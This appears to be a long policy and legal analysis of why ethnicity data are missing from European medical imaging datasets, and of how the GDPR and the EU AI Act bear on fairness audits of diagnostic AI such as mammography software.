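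Sweden does not register ethnicity, but it has unusually good data on origin. The population register holds each resident's country of birth and usually the parents' too, and researchers with ethical approval can link it to health records through the personal identity number. Drefahl, Wallace and colleagues (2020) did this in *A population-based cohort study of socio-demographic risk factors for COVID-19 deaths in Sweden* and found that immigrants from low- and middle-income countries had a higher risk of dying from COVID-19, but not from other causes.

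A similar link could in principle provide country of birth for the women in the Swedish screening trial MASAI, which did not collect race or ethnicity. Country of birth would not identify the Sami or most Swedish Roma, whose families have often lived in Sweden for centuries. Sweden also has its own reasons to be cautious about recording ethnicity. It opened a state institute for racial biology in 1922, and in 2013 journalists revealed that police in southern Sweden had kept a register of several thousand Roma, including children.

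The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe body, has repeatedly asked governments to collect equality data, provided that people take part voluntarily, choose their own categories and remain anonymous. These conditions address much of the historical objection, but a later government could still misuse a file that an earlier one had set up with good intentions. The risk is smaller for a medical audit if the labels stay in a research file and never enter a population register.

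### Refusals by ethics boards and data-protection officers

A hospital may hold demographic data and still be unable to give it to researchers. Before a project starts, an ethics board usually reviews the protocol, and the hospital's data-protection officer advises on whether the processing is lawful. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, researchers may use only the personal data that their purpose requires. If the protocol says the aim is to detect tumours, a reviewer can reasonably ask why the team needs patients' ethnicity. The team can answer much more easily if the protocol also includes a fairness audit and names the groups and the planned comparison.

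No one knows how often ethics boards refuse to let researchers collect demographic data. None of the reviews above counted refusals, and a dataset without ethnicity looks the same whether a board struck the field from the protocol or the researchers never requested it. Only 10 of Wen and colleagues' 21 skin datasets reported ethical approval, and only 26 of the 94 eye datasets gave any details of it. For the rest, an outsider can't tell whether any board considered the question.

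There is some evidence that approval shapes datasets more generally. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025), a paper on medical imaging datasets by a largely European group, reports that regulatory constraints determine, before collection begins, what data can be collected. It also describes a conflict between the need for metadata to test fairness and the duty to protect privacy. Khan and colleagues list the difficulty of understanding and working through governance rules among the barriers for researchers. None of this shows that the law required a particular refusal. A cautious officer may refuse a lawful request because approving an unlawful one has consequences for the officer, while refusing a variable usually has none.

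### How a curator deletes the attribute

The DICOM standard also includes rules for de-identifying the image header. A long table lists an action for each field, such as removing it, emptying it, replacing its value or keeping it. Curators start with a strict set of actions called the basic profile and can add options that relax or tighten it. One option, "retain patient characteristics", is designed for researchers who need to know what kind of patient is in the image.

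| Header field | Basic profile | With patient characteristics retained |
|---|---|---|
| Name and patient number | Emptied or replaced | Emptied or replaced |
| Date of birth | Emptied or replaced | Emptied or replaced |
| Age | Removed | Kept |
| Sex | Emptied or replaced | Kept |
| Ethnicity | Removed | Kept |

A typical release goes through these steps:

1. The hospital copies the images from its archive, so the originals and their headers remain intact.
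2. De-identification software reads each header and applies the chosen action to every field. It replaces the patient number with a code, which allows several images of one person to stay together.
3. The software or a member of staff looks for names and dates in the image itself, because some machines write them into the picture.
4. The curator adds a separate table, linked by the code, with the diagnosis and any other clinical information.
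5. Someone checks a sample of the files and releases them.

A curator can remove ethnicity at step 2 just by using the basic profile without the option. Ethnicity can also be missing from the original header, since hospitals that record it often keep it in another system. In that case it reaches researchers only if somebody adds it at step 4.

Image headers alone do not reliably show whether a project has demographic data. INCISIVE's protocol removed sex and age from the headers, but the project still had both in its clinical tables. Tsave and colleagues explain that the removal was meant to avoid redundancy. The hospitals did not follow the protocol perfectly, and 2,000 images still had the patient's sex in the header and 2,098 still had the age. One cause was that the tool for checking files before upload was optional.

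American curators can follow a simpler rule. Under Safe Harbor, one of the two de-identification methods in the US health privacy regulations, a hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and must not know of a way to identify the patient from what is left. Race, ethnicity and sex are not on the list, and age is restricted only from 90 upwards. The GDPR has no such list, so a European curator who wants to call the data anonymous has to judge the risk of identification case by case. The safest choice is to delete every attribute that is not strictly needed.

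### How four ordinary attributes single out a patient

The privacy concern is real, and k-anonymity is the usual way to make it precise. Latanya Sweeney defined it in *k-anonymity: a model for protecting privacy* (2002). The curator lists the attributes an outsider might already know about someone, called quasi-identifiers. The data are k-anonymous if each combination of their values that occurs in the data is shared by at least k people. Sweeney had earlier estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

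Suppose two hospitals release chest X-rays of 22 patients, with the diagnosis attached to each:

| Age | Sex | Ethnicity | Hospital | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Female | Majority | North | 14 |
| 57 | Female | Somali | South | 3 |
| 57 | Male | Somali | North | 2 |
| 63 | Female | Somali | North | 2 |
| 57 | Female | Somali | North | 1 |

A neighbour who knows that a 57-year-old Somali woman had an X-ray at the North hospital can find her row and read her diagnosis. She is the only person with that combination, so k is 1.

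Deleting ethnicity would hide her among 15 women aged 57 at the North hospital. The smallest remaining groups would have two patients each, so k would rise to 2. The curator could also raise k to 2 while keeping ethnicity available for an audit. Deleting the hospital would put her in a group of four, and replacing exact age with the band 55 to 64 would put her in a group of three. The combination of details identifies her, so the curator can choose which one to remove or make less precise.

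In practice, data holders want a k higher than 2, often 5 or 10. Whether they can reach it depends on the size of the minority and the number of other attributes. In the programme from the first section, 2,500 of the 50,000 women screened belong to a minority. If they are spread evenly across 20 single-year ages and 10 hospitals, each combination of age and hospital has 12 or 13 women. A minority of 100 women would average one woman for every two combinations. Grouping ages into four five-year bands and removing hospital names would put those 100 women in groups of about 25.

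Real populations are less evenly divided than this, so some groups would be much smaller than the average. Without the hospital names, an auditor also cannot check whether a gap between ethnic groups comes from differences between hospitals or their machines. The chest X-ray studies showed that this is a serious possibility.

A high k doesn't prevent every disclosure. If all five people in a group have cancer, the neighbour learns the diagnosis without knowing which record is whose. K-anonymity also covers only the attributes the curator listed, but a medical image may itself be recognisable.

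### Matching the images themselves

In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues tested whether a neural network could tell if two chest X-rays came from the same patient. They trained it on pairs of images from ChestX-ray14, a public American collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, in which a code shows which images belong to the same person. They then tested it on images from patients who were not in the training data.

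The network gave the right answer for 95.6% of pairs, with an AUC of 0.994. It could still recognise people when the two images were taken ten or more years apart. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the system one X-ray and had it search for others of the same person. The image it ranked first was of the right patient 99.6% of the time, and up to 94.4% of the time on collections from other sources.

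To exploit this, an attacker needs an X-ray of a known person, for example from a hospital leak or an employer's medical check. The attacker could then search a public dataset for the same person and read whatever information the curator attached to the images. The experiment shows that the matching step is feasible, which many curators would have assumed was impossible. It did not put names to anonymous patients, and its search results came from a setting where the data included another image of the patient.

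Head scans carry the more familiar risk that someone could be recognised by their face. For *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019), Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues photographed 84 volunteers and reconstructed their faces from MRI scans. Face-recognition software picked the right scan for 70 of them. Curators can remove the face from a head scan, but they can't prevent identification from a chest X-ray by removing any single part.

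*Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs* (2023), a later paper from the group that ran the chest X-ray experiment, instead trained a network to distort X-rays slightly so that they would be harder to match but still useful for diagnosis. A matching network retrained on the distorted images reached an AUC of 57.7%, compared with 81.8% on the originals in the same test (50% is equivalent to guessing). Diagnostic performance fell only a little. This is promising, but a better matching method might recover some of what the distortion hides.

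These results weaken the case for deleting ethnicity as a safeguard. If an attacker can match the image, they can identify the patient with or without the ethnicity field. Deleting the field hides the patient's ethnicity but still exposes the diagnosis, which is usually more damaging. The results better support restricting who can download the images, which would allow datasets to keep ethnicity.

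### Which causes are legal

The clearest legal barrier is the French ruling, which applies to statistical studies of diversity. Across the EU, a team is right to leave out ethnicity if it has not identified a GDPR exception for using it. The legal standard for anonymous data can also rule out releasing detailed combinations of patient data, such as exact age, ethnicity and hospital.

The law does not explain most of the other gaps well. Age and sex are not special category data, yet most public eye imaging datasets had neither. The US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray14 without race, although American rules would have allowed it. British screening centres working under the same law differ widely in how often they record ethnicity. German and Swedish hospitals follow national custom rather than a general ban on asking patients. The DICOM standard includes an option to keep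 ethnicity, so curators decide whether to remove it from a header. Refusals by ethics boards and data-protection officers may or may not be due to the law, depending on the reasons given in each case.

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in Europe. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by asking hospitals whether they have a field for ethnicity or country of birth, how often staff fill it in, whether anyone has refused a request to use it, and which de-identification settings they apply. The answers would also show how much a change in the law can achieve. If a curator deleted the attribute, the hospital usually still has it and could use it in an audit under a suitable legal exception, but an exception for using sensitive data would not help if nobody asked the patients for the information.

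## When does the GDPR allow ethnicity to be recorded and used?

A hospital may record patients' ethnicity for a fairness audit if it can show that the audit needs the information, has a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and fits one of the exceptions in Article 9. The last condition is usually the hardest to meet. Any organisation can ask patients for explicit consent, but the resulting data will be incomplete, and most of the other exceptions apply only where an EU or national law supports them.

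Suppose a public hospital in an EU country uses AI software to help read mammograms. It runs the programme from the first section, with 50,000 women and 300 cancers, about 15 of which are in women from a minority group. The hospital knows each woman's age and diagnosis but has never asked about ethnicity. It now wants women to report their own ethnicity so that it can compare the software's sensitivity between groups.

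### What the audit needs

Under purpose limitation in Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for a specific purpose and may not later use them for an incompatible one. The hospital has yet to collect the ethnicity data, so it can name the audit as the purpose when it asks for them. It collected the mammograms and diagnoses for screening and treatment, so using them in an audit is a further use.

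Article 5 treats further use for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place. For any other kind of audit, the hospital has to weigh the factors in Article 6(4), such as how closely the two purposes are connected and how the new use could affect patients. Checking the software that reads these women's mammograms is close to the original purpose, so the hospital has a good case for compatibility. A company that wanted the records for an unrelated product would have a weaker case.

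Data minimisation, also in Article 5, requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Since the audit needs labels only for the 300 women with cancer and a sample of the others, a reviewer could reasonably object to a permanent ethnicity field for all 50,000. But the data must also be adequate, and 15 cancers in the minority group are far too few to show a moderate gap. The same principle supports pooling data from several years or hospitals until the minority has enough cancers, because even a small audit is hard to justify if it cannot detect such a gap.

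The hospital should also use the broadest ethnic categories that still let it answer the question, and age bands if it doesn't need exact ages. Since it would be processing special category data on a large scale, it must assess the risks to patients in writing before it starts (Article 35).

### A legal basis and an exception

To process ethnicity, an organisation needs both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9. In case C-667/21 (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this applies to organisations relying on the health-care exception. A public hospital will normally use Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest that EU or national law assigns to it. A software company will more often use Article 6(1)(f), its legitimate interests, and must then show that patients' interests do not outweigh its own. Legitimate interest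 is not an exception under Article 9, so a company cannot process ethnicity on that ground alone, even if it has an excellent reason to test for bias.

Age and sex are not special category data on their own, but in this dataset they are part of a record showing that a particular woman had a mammogram and whether she had cancer. In practice, the hospital therefore has to handle the whole record as health data, and it needs an Article 9 exception for the audit even if it leaves ethnicity out. To include ethnicity, the hospital has to show that the exception covers ethnicity too and that the audit needs it. Data-protection officers may overestimate how much this adds, since it is a smaller step than going from ordinary data to special category data.

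Five of the exceptions in Article 9(2) could apply.

| Exception | What it covers | Does it depend on another law? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Explicit consent | Purposes the patient has agreed to | No, but EU or national law can rule consent out |
| (g) Substantial public interest | Purposes set out in an EU or national law | Yes |
| (h) Health care | Diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services | Yes, or a contract with a health professional |
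| (i) Public health | Includes the quality and safety of care and of medical devices | Yes |
| (j) Research and statistics | Scientific research and statistics with Article 89 safeguards | Yes |

### Consent, and the women who refuse

Any organisation can ask for explicit consent. The woman must agree in a clear statement, such as a signed form, after the hospital explains what it will do with her answer. She must be able to refuse without any effect on her care, and to withdraw her consent later as easily as she gave it. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, consent given to a public authority may not be free if there is a clear imbalance of power. A public hospital should therefore tell her that screening does not depend on her answer.

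For an audit, the more serious problem is that some groups refuse more often than others. *Balancing Bias Mitigation and Data Protection in AI-Driven Healthcare* (Doğan, 2025) cites British health-service data in which Black people opted out of sharing their records more often than White or Asian people, and studies in which people with poorer health or lower socioeconomic status were more often missing from research databases.

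A higher refusal rate in one group does not by itself distort that group's measured sensitivity. Suppose the software finds 80 of 100 cancers in women from the minority, and half of the women refuse, at the same rate whether or not the software found their cancer. Among the remaining women, it would be expected to have found 40 of 50 cancers, which is still 80%, although the 95% confidence interval widens from about 71–87% to 67–89%.

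The estimate becomes biased if refusal is related to whether the software found the cancer. Suppose the software finds 85 of 100 cancers in the majority and 80 of 100 in the minority. In the majority, 80% of women consent whether or not the software found their cancer. In the minority, 80% of the women whose cancers it found consent, but only half of those whose cancers it missed, perhaps because they are angry with the hospital. The audit then includes 64 found cancers and 10 missed ones in the minority, a sensitivity of 86.5%. It therefore shows the software performing about 1.5 points better in the minority, when it actually performs 5 points worse.

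The hospital can avoid most of this by asking at the screening appointment, before anyone knows who has cancer. This would also include women who later die of a missed cancer, whom it could not ask afterwards. But the hospital would then collect ethnicity from thousands of women whose answers the audit will never use. It could reduce the intrusion by deleting those answers once follow-up is complete and it has drawn its sample of healthy women.

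The other exceptions remove the need for a separate consent form and make it possible to link records to a source that already includes ethnicity, where one exists. Some answers may still be missing, because a woman can decline to state her ethnicity.

### Public interest and public health

The supporting law determines who can use the exception for substantial public interest. That law must be proportionate to its aim and include specific measures to protect people, so a general commitment to equality is unlikely to be enough.

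Britain passed a suitable law in 2018, while it was still in the EU. Its Data Protection Act allows organisations to process data on ethnicity and a few other characteristics to review whether groups receive equal treatment. An audit of screening software fits that wording well. Organisations may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and they must stop using a person's data if that person tells them to in writing.

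A narrower provision in Dutch law allows an organisation to use ethnic data to give a minority preferential treatment that reduces an existing disadvantage. The organisation must rely on objective criteria, such as where the person, their parents or their grandparents were born, and must stop using the data if the person objects in writing. A fairness audit fits this provision less easily, because measuring a gap does not give anyone preferential treatment.

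The wording of the public health exception is the closest match, because it expressly covers ensuring high standards of quality and safety for medical devices, which include mammography software. But this exception also requires an EU or national law that provides for suitable safeguards, in particular professional secrecy. A health authority with a legal duty to monitor screening quality is well placed to use it. A software company would need a law that covers its own processing, and a general duty to make safe products may not be specific enough about ethnicity.

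The hospital may also be able to treat the audit as part of managing its services. The recitals mention quality control in this context, and staff bound by professional secrecy would carry out the audit. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets healthcare institutions reuse data they already lawfully hold for quality assurance, research and statistics. This could make an internal audit fairly simple for a hospital that has recorded ethnicity, but it does not help much if the hospital still has to ask patients, since the Act covers the reuse of stored data.

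### Research, and where it ends

The research exception best suits a university hospital that wants to publish its audit. It also depends on EU or national law, and national laws vary. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research with special category data without consent if the interest in the research substantially outweighs the patient's interest in not having the data used. Dutch law allows such research if it serves a public interest and asking for explicit consent is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In Sweden, a research project that uses special category data needs ethical approval, as the study linking country of birth to COVID-19 deaths did.

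Article 89 then requires safeguards, above all for data minimisation. If the researchers can achieve their purpose with data that do not identify anyone, they must use such data. Otherwise, they usually pseudonymise the data. In the example, one team could keep the key that connects codes to patients while another computes the sensitivities, and only the totals would leave the hospital. National law may also relax some of the patients' rights, such as the right to object, where exercising them would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

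Article 9(4) lets countries add further conditions for genetic, biometric and health data. It does not mention ethnicity, but a mammography dataset contains health data, so these conditions still affect an audit. Ireland, one of the stricter countries, made explicit consent the normal safeguard for health research in its Health Research Regulations of 2018, though a committee can waive it if the public interest significantly outweighs the need for consent. Amendments in 2021 relaxed the rule for some reviews of existing records. An audit pooling patients from Ireland and Germany could therefore need consent forms in one country and a documented balancing of interests in the other. These differences make it harder to pool data across countries, which researchers need to do to study small minorities.

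The GDPR does not define scientific research. Its recitals call for a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded research, so a company is not excluded. But the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote in a 2020 opinion that research should aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing rather than mainly serve private interests. The same calculation can fall on either side of this line:

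- A university team that audits the software under a published protocol and reports the result, whatever it is, is doing research.
- A hospital that checks its software and acts on the result internally is doing quality control, and should look to the health-care or public health exception.
- A company that tests a product before release and keeps the results confidential is mostly doing product development, and has a weak claim to the research exception.

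When a company pays a university to audit its model, whether the research exception applies depends largely on whether the university controls the method and publication. If the audit finds a gap and the company then wants to use the same ethnicity labels to retrain the model, that is a new purpose, which the exception may not cover.

### Facts that reveal ethnicity indirectly

The Court of Justice's August 2022 ruling in case C-184/20 made it harder for a hospital to avoid Article 9 by recording country of birth instead of ethnicity. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required people in certain public posts to declare their private interests, including details about a spouse or partner. The authorities published much of this online, and readers could often deduce a person's sexual orientation from the partner's name. The Court held that publishing such data counts as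 processing special category data, even though the declarations don't include anyone's sexual orientation.

The reasoning also applies to ethnic origin. One can deduce a patient's ethnic origin fairly confidently from a birthplace in Somalia, but can deduce very little from one in Sweden. The Court did not say how reliable a deduction must be, and in a 2023 case involving Meta (C-252/21) it added that the ban does not depend on whether the revealed information is correct. If a hospital collects country of birth, mother tongue or parents' origin in order to sort patients by ethnic background, it should assume that Article 9 applies. The same goes for ethnicity that software estimates from a surname.

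Read literally, the ruling might cover the mammogram itself, since a separate model by Khara and colleagues could predict a woman's race from one. This would make little difference, because the mammogram is already health data.

Country of birth may still be a better choice than ethnicity, because some countries have it in a register and patients may find the question less intrusive, but using it does not avoid the law.

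### Coded data in someone else's hands

The second important ruling concerns data that one organisation collects and then passes to another. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they deserved compensation. It gave the consultancy Deloitte the comments, labelled with codes that only the Board could match to names. Some respondents complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

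In September 2025, in case C-413/23 P, the Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects the data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them. The Board therefore could not avoid the duty by arguing that Deloitte saw only codes. The Court applied the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

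Suppose the hospital sends a university a coded table with each woman's age band, ethnicity, diagnosis and software result. The table remains special category data for the hospital, which needs an exception to record the ethnicity and to share the table. The hospital also has to tell the women that a university will receive it. The table might fall outside the GDPR for the university, unless a rare combination of details makes a woman identifiable.

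The ruling makes audits easier for recipients, especially if the law or a contract forbids them from re-identifying anyone and technical controls support the ban. It does not help a hospital that has no ethnicity data and needs permission to ask for it.

### Does the GDPR permit these audits or prevent them?

In *Using Sensitive Data to Prevent Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the GDPR prohibits organisations from using special category data to test for discrimination in many circumstances. Their main example is an employer checking hiring software. The employer has trouble obtaining freely given consent from job applicants, and the other exceptions seldom apply.

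A hospital is in a better position than that employer because it can often use the exceptions for research, health care or public health. Patients also depend on it less directly than job applicants depend on a prospective employer, though some may still feel pressure to agree. For hospitals, the argument is strongest in countries where no national law clearly supports the audit.

Doğan argues that medical AI faces a broader problem, which she calls the identification paradox. Detecting bias requires demographic detail, but each added detail makes patients easier to identify. Anonymised data may lack the information needed for an audit, while using pseudonymised data brings legal obligations that could discourage developers. She applies this argument to the European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation under which national bodies will give researchers and companies access to health data,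 anonymised by default.

The paradox is real for small groups, but Doğan overstates the conflict. Anonymised data can include ethnicity if the curator removes or coarsens other details, as the k-anonymity example showed. Under the same regulation, the national bodies must provide pseudonymised data if an applicant shows that anonymised data will not achieve the purpose. Doğan also cites research suggesting that 15 demographic attributes can make 99.98% of Americans unique, but a basic audit by ethnicity and age uses far fewer attributes.

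The argument that the GDPR already permits audits is convincing for public and university hospitals in countries with a workable research law. These hospitals can ask patients their ethnicity at the appointment, keep the answers in a coded file and publish only the totals. British practice supports this argument, because screening centres there work under nearly the same rules and some routinely record ethnicity.

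The view that the GDPR blocks audits is convincing for a software company that wants to test a product for several countries before release. Under the GDPR itself, consent may be the only option the company can use in every country, and national law can limit even that. The AI Act's Article 4a exception is meant for such companies, among others. For everyone else, the evidence that the GDPR blocks audits in practice consists mainly of legal analysis and reports of cautious review.

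### The pending amendments

The separate package of GDPR amendments proposed by the Commission in November 2025 is still under negotiation. Its most disputed change to the definition of personal data was that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if someone else can. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion. They wanted the definition to say what personal data is, "instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

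The Council, which represents the national governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the European Union, 2026). The position keeps the present definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, as White reported. Under a June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EDPB would issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents a recipient from identifying people. The draft also states that data which are not personal in one organisation's hands can become personal when that organisation passes them to another that can identify someone. This would change little for the hospital and the university because the 2025 ruling already applies, but clearer guidance on pseudonymisation techniques would still be useful.

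The research provisions matter more for audits. The Commission's proposal would give the GDPR its first express definition of scientific research, as the law firm William Fry explains in *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). The Council's first draft dropped the definition, but its Presidency later suggested a new one in a Council note after several governments asked for it. The June draft describes research as methodical, independent work that follows the ethical standards of its field and adds to society's general knowledge. Private companies can carry it out, and it may serve commercial interests.

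The June draft would also confirm that researchers need no separate compatibility test when they reuse existing data, and that research can use either a public task or a legitimate interest as its legal basis under Article 6. The joint opinion supported the harmonised definition and the use of legitimate interest, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. These changes would help a hospital reuse old mammograms, but the research exception in Article 9 would still require an EU or national law, so the differences between countries would remain.

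The June draft would also add an exception for special category data in AI development, but only for data that end up in a dataset incidentally, despite efforts to keep them out. It would not apply where the data are necessary for the purpose, as ethnicity data are in an audit. For detecting bias, the draft refers developers to the existing exceptions in Article 9(2) and to the AI Act.

### Objections, and Parliament's delay

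Privacy groups think the package goes too far. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital-rights organisations, argues that the Commission's amendments would weaken purpose limitation by making it easier to relabel the reuse of data as AI development or scientific research. A company could then seek access to hospital records by calling ordinary product development "research". The June draft would require research to be independent work that adds to general knowledge, which would give regulators a reason to refuse, though they would have to judge each case individually.

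noyb's *AI*, a statement by the Vienna-based privacy group of that name, attacks an article in the October text on processing personal data for AI. In its reading, companies' interests in AI would generally override people's right to data protection, and the safeguards mentioned in the article would apply anyway. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the legal basis as shaky but notes that it stays within Article 6 and that people would keep the right to object. Even on noyb's reading, a presumption about legitimate interests would not by itself lift the ban in Article 9, so it would not let a company process ethnicity. The two accounts also disagree about the vote. noyb reports that Germany supported the text, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

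Business groups have the opposite complaint. The Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026), a group of federations from eleven countries, called it a mistake to drop the revised definition of personal data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that much of the remaining reform is now in recitals and EDPB guidance, which are not binding in the way an article is. This may also be a problem for a hospital's data-protection officer, since a recital that favours research gives less protection than an article if a regulator later disagrees.

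The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position on the Digital Omnibus. In June 2026, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely keeps GDPR safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*. In October, Rudl reported that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' organisation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December 2026 that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split within the EPP, its largest group. Talks with the Council cannot begin until Parliament has a position, so a hospital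 planning an audit now has to work with the current GDPR.

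## Does EU AI law require testing across demographic groups?

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk imaging software to examine their data for bias and take measures against it, but it has no article requiring them to compare error rates between ethnic groups. Whether they must do so anyway depends on a few qualifying words that no court has yet interpreted. These duties will apply to medical devices only from 2 August 2028, and a law under negotiation could remove most of them before then.

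### How imaging software becomes high-risk

A program that looks for cancer on mammograms becomes a high-risk AI system in four steps:

1. It has a medical purpose, so it is a medical device under the MDR.
2. The MDR sorts devices into four classes, from I (low risk) to III (high risk). Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions belongs in class IIa or higher.
3. Devices in those classes need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. There were 51 of them under the MDR in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).
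4. Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes an AI system high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law in Annex I, and if that law requires a third-party assessment. Section A of Annex I includes the MDR.

All the high-risk duties apply to AI in products covered by Section A. For products covered by Section B, which include cars and aircraft, the AI Act leaves nearly everything to each sector's own legislation.

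The MDR lets a hospital develop software for use only on its own patients without involving a notified body, if it meets certain conditions. Read literally, Article 6(1) of the AI Act does not make such software high-risk, so a hospital's own model may avoid duties that an equivalent commercial product has to meet.

The provider is responsible for most of the work on bias. A hospital that buys the software must follow its instructions and monitor its performance, but does not have to examine the training data. Some public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, which leaves out most diagnostic devices.

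### The wording of the duties

The Digital Omnibus moved the exception for sensitive data out of Article 10 but did not change the duties on bias, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The main provisions are these:

| Provision | What the provider must do | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(f) | Examine the data sets for possible biases | Biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination |
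| Article 10(2)(g) | Detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | "Appropriate" measures |
| Article 10(2)(h) | Identify data gaps and how to address them | Gaps that prevent compliance |
| Article 10(3) | Use representative data with suitable statistical properties for the groups concerned | "Sufficiently"; "where applicable" |
| Article 10(4) | Take account of the setting in which hospitals will use the system | As far as the intended purpose requires |
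| Article 13(3)(b)(v) | State performance for specific groups in the instructions for use | "When appropriate" |
| Annex IV | Record accuracy for specific groups in the technical documentation | "As applicable" |

Although Article 10 is about data sets rather than error rates, a provider that only counts who is in its test data is interpreting the examination too narrowly. Such a count would resemble the fairness check in the INCISIVE repository, which measured who was in the data but not how well a model worked for them. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance. If a test set cannot show how the software performs for some of its intended patients, it has a shortcoming the provider should at least notice.

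Article 10(3) concerns the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The provider has some control over which groups these are, because it writes the intended purpose. It could limit its software to women over 50, and hospitals could comply. But it could hardly exclude ethnic minorities from software for a public screening programme.

Article 10(4) makes foreign data less useful. Under Article 42, a model trained and tested on data from the setting where it is intended to be used is presumed to meet Article 10(4). A model trained and tested only on data from Atlanta gets no such presumption in Malmö. The setting also includes the mammography machines and whether two people read each image, so a provider should consider these as well as the population.

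Annex IV is the most explicit about groups. It requires the technical documentation to state the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is intended to be used, and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The notified body reads this documentation, but hospitals and patients normally do not. Hospitals receive the instructions for use, which must include results by group only "when appropriate". A provider that had found a large gap in accuracy between groups would probably still have to disclose it in the instructions, because they must also describe known circumstances that may put health or fundamental rights at risk.

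### Does the Act require "bias testing"?

The Act more or less requires bias testing. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before they sell it, and Article 10 requires them to take measures to detect bias. Neither article specifies which groups to compare, which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. The only demographic group either names is people under 18, in a paragraph on risk management that also mentions "other vulnerable groups".

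Testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose. The provider chooses them, subject to the notified body's assessment, and the choice can determine whether testing finds a gap between groups. In the German chest X-ray study, nearly all the models had a significant racial gap in false alarms at the Boston hospital, but a provider that had chosen AUC could have reported no significant gap for any of them.

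The threshold matters just as much. Suppose a mammogram model has a true sensitivity of 85% in both the majority and a minority that makes up 5% of women screened, and that 6 in 1,000 women have cancer. The provider decides in advance on the largest shortfall in sensitivity it will tolerate in the minority, and the model passes if the 95% interval for the gap excludes any larger shortfall. The table shows roughly how many cancers the provider needs for this fair model to have an 80% chance of passing.

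| Largest tolerated shortfall | Cancers in the minority | Women screened in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 26 | 88,000 |
| 10 points | 105 | 350,000 |
| 5 points | 420 | 1.4 million |

With a tolerance of 20 points, data from two programmes of 50,000 women each would be enough. But a pass would show only that the software probably does not miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in the minority than in the majority. A tolerance of 5 points would be much more informative, but no single programme of that size could supply the data. The Act does not specify which of these tests is adequate, or whether a provider that can run only the first should test at all.

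### The case for testing by ethnicity

The argument for a duty to test by ethnicity starts from the harms listed in Article 10(2)(f). A missed cancer affects a woman's health. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 also prohibits ethnic discrimination in health care, including indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Using one cut-off for everyone could be such a practice if the software misses more cancers in one group. Recital 67 of the AI Act, which explains the data rules, mentions racial and ethnic groups among those that biased systems may harm.

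The article refers to *possible* biases that are likely to affect health. On the more natural reading, the bias only has to be possible, and its effect on health has to be likely if the bias exists. A provider of breast-screening software therefore probably couldn't avoid the requirement by arguing that ethnic bias is unlikely because the best audits have found small gaps or none. Those audits also covered particular products and had very few cancers in some groups.

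Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Researchers have published comparisons of imaging models' performance across racial groups since at least 2020, so a provider can't easily claim that the risk was unforeseeable. A provider that has to take measures to detect a possible ethnic gap in performance needs ethnicity labels or a reliable substitute.

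### The case that documenting a gap is enough

The argument against a testing requirement relies on the AI Act's qualifying words. Measures must be "appropriate" and data "sufficiently" representative, which allows for limits on the data a provider can reasonably obtain. Article 10(2)(h) provides for gaps in the data. Under Article 9(3), risk management covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving adequate technical information. A provider without ethnicity labels can still tell hospitals that it has not tested the software by ethnicity.

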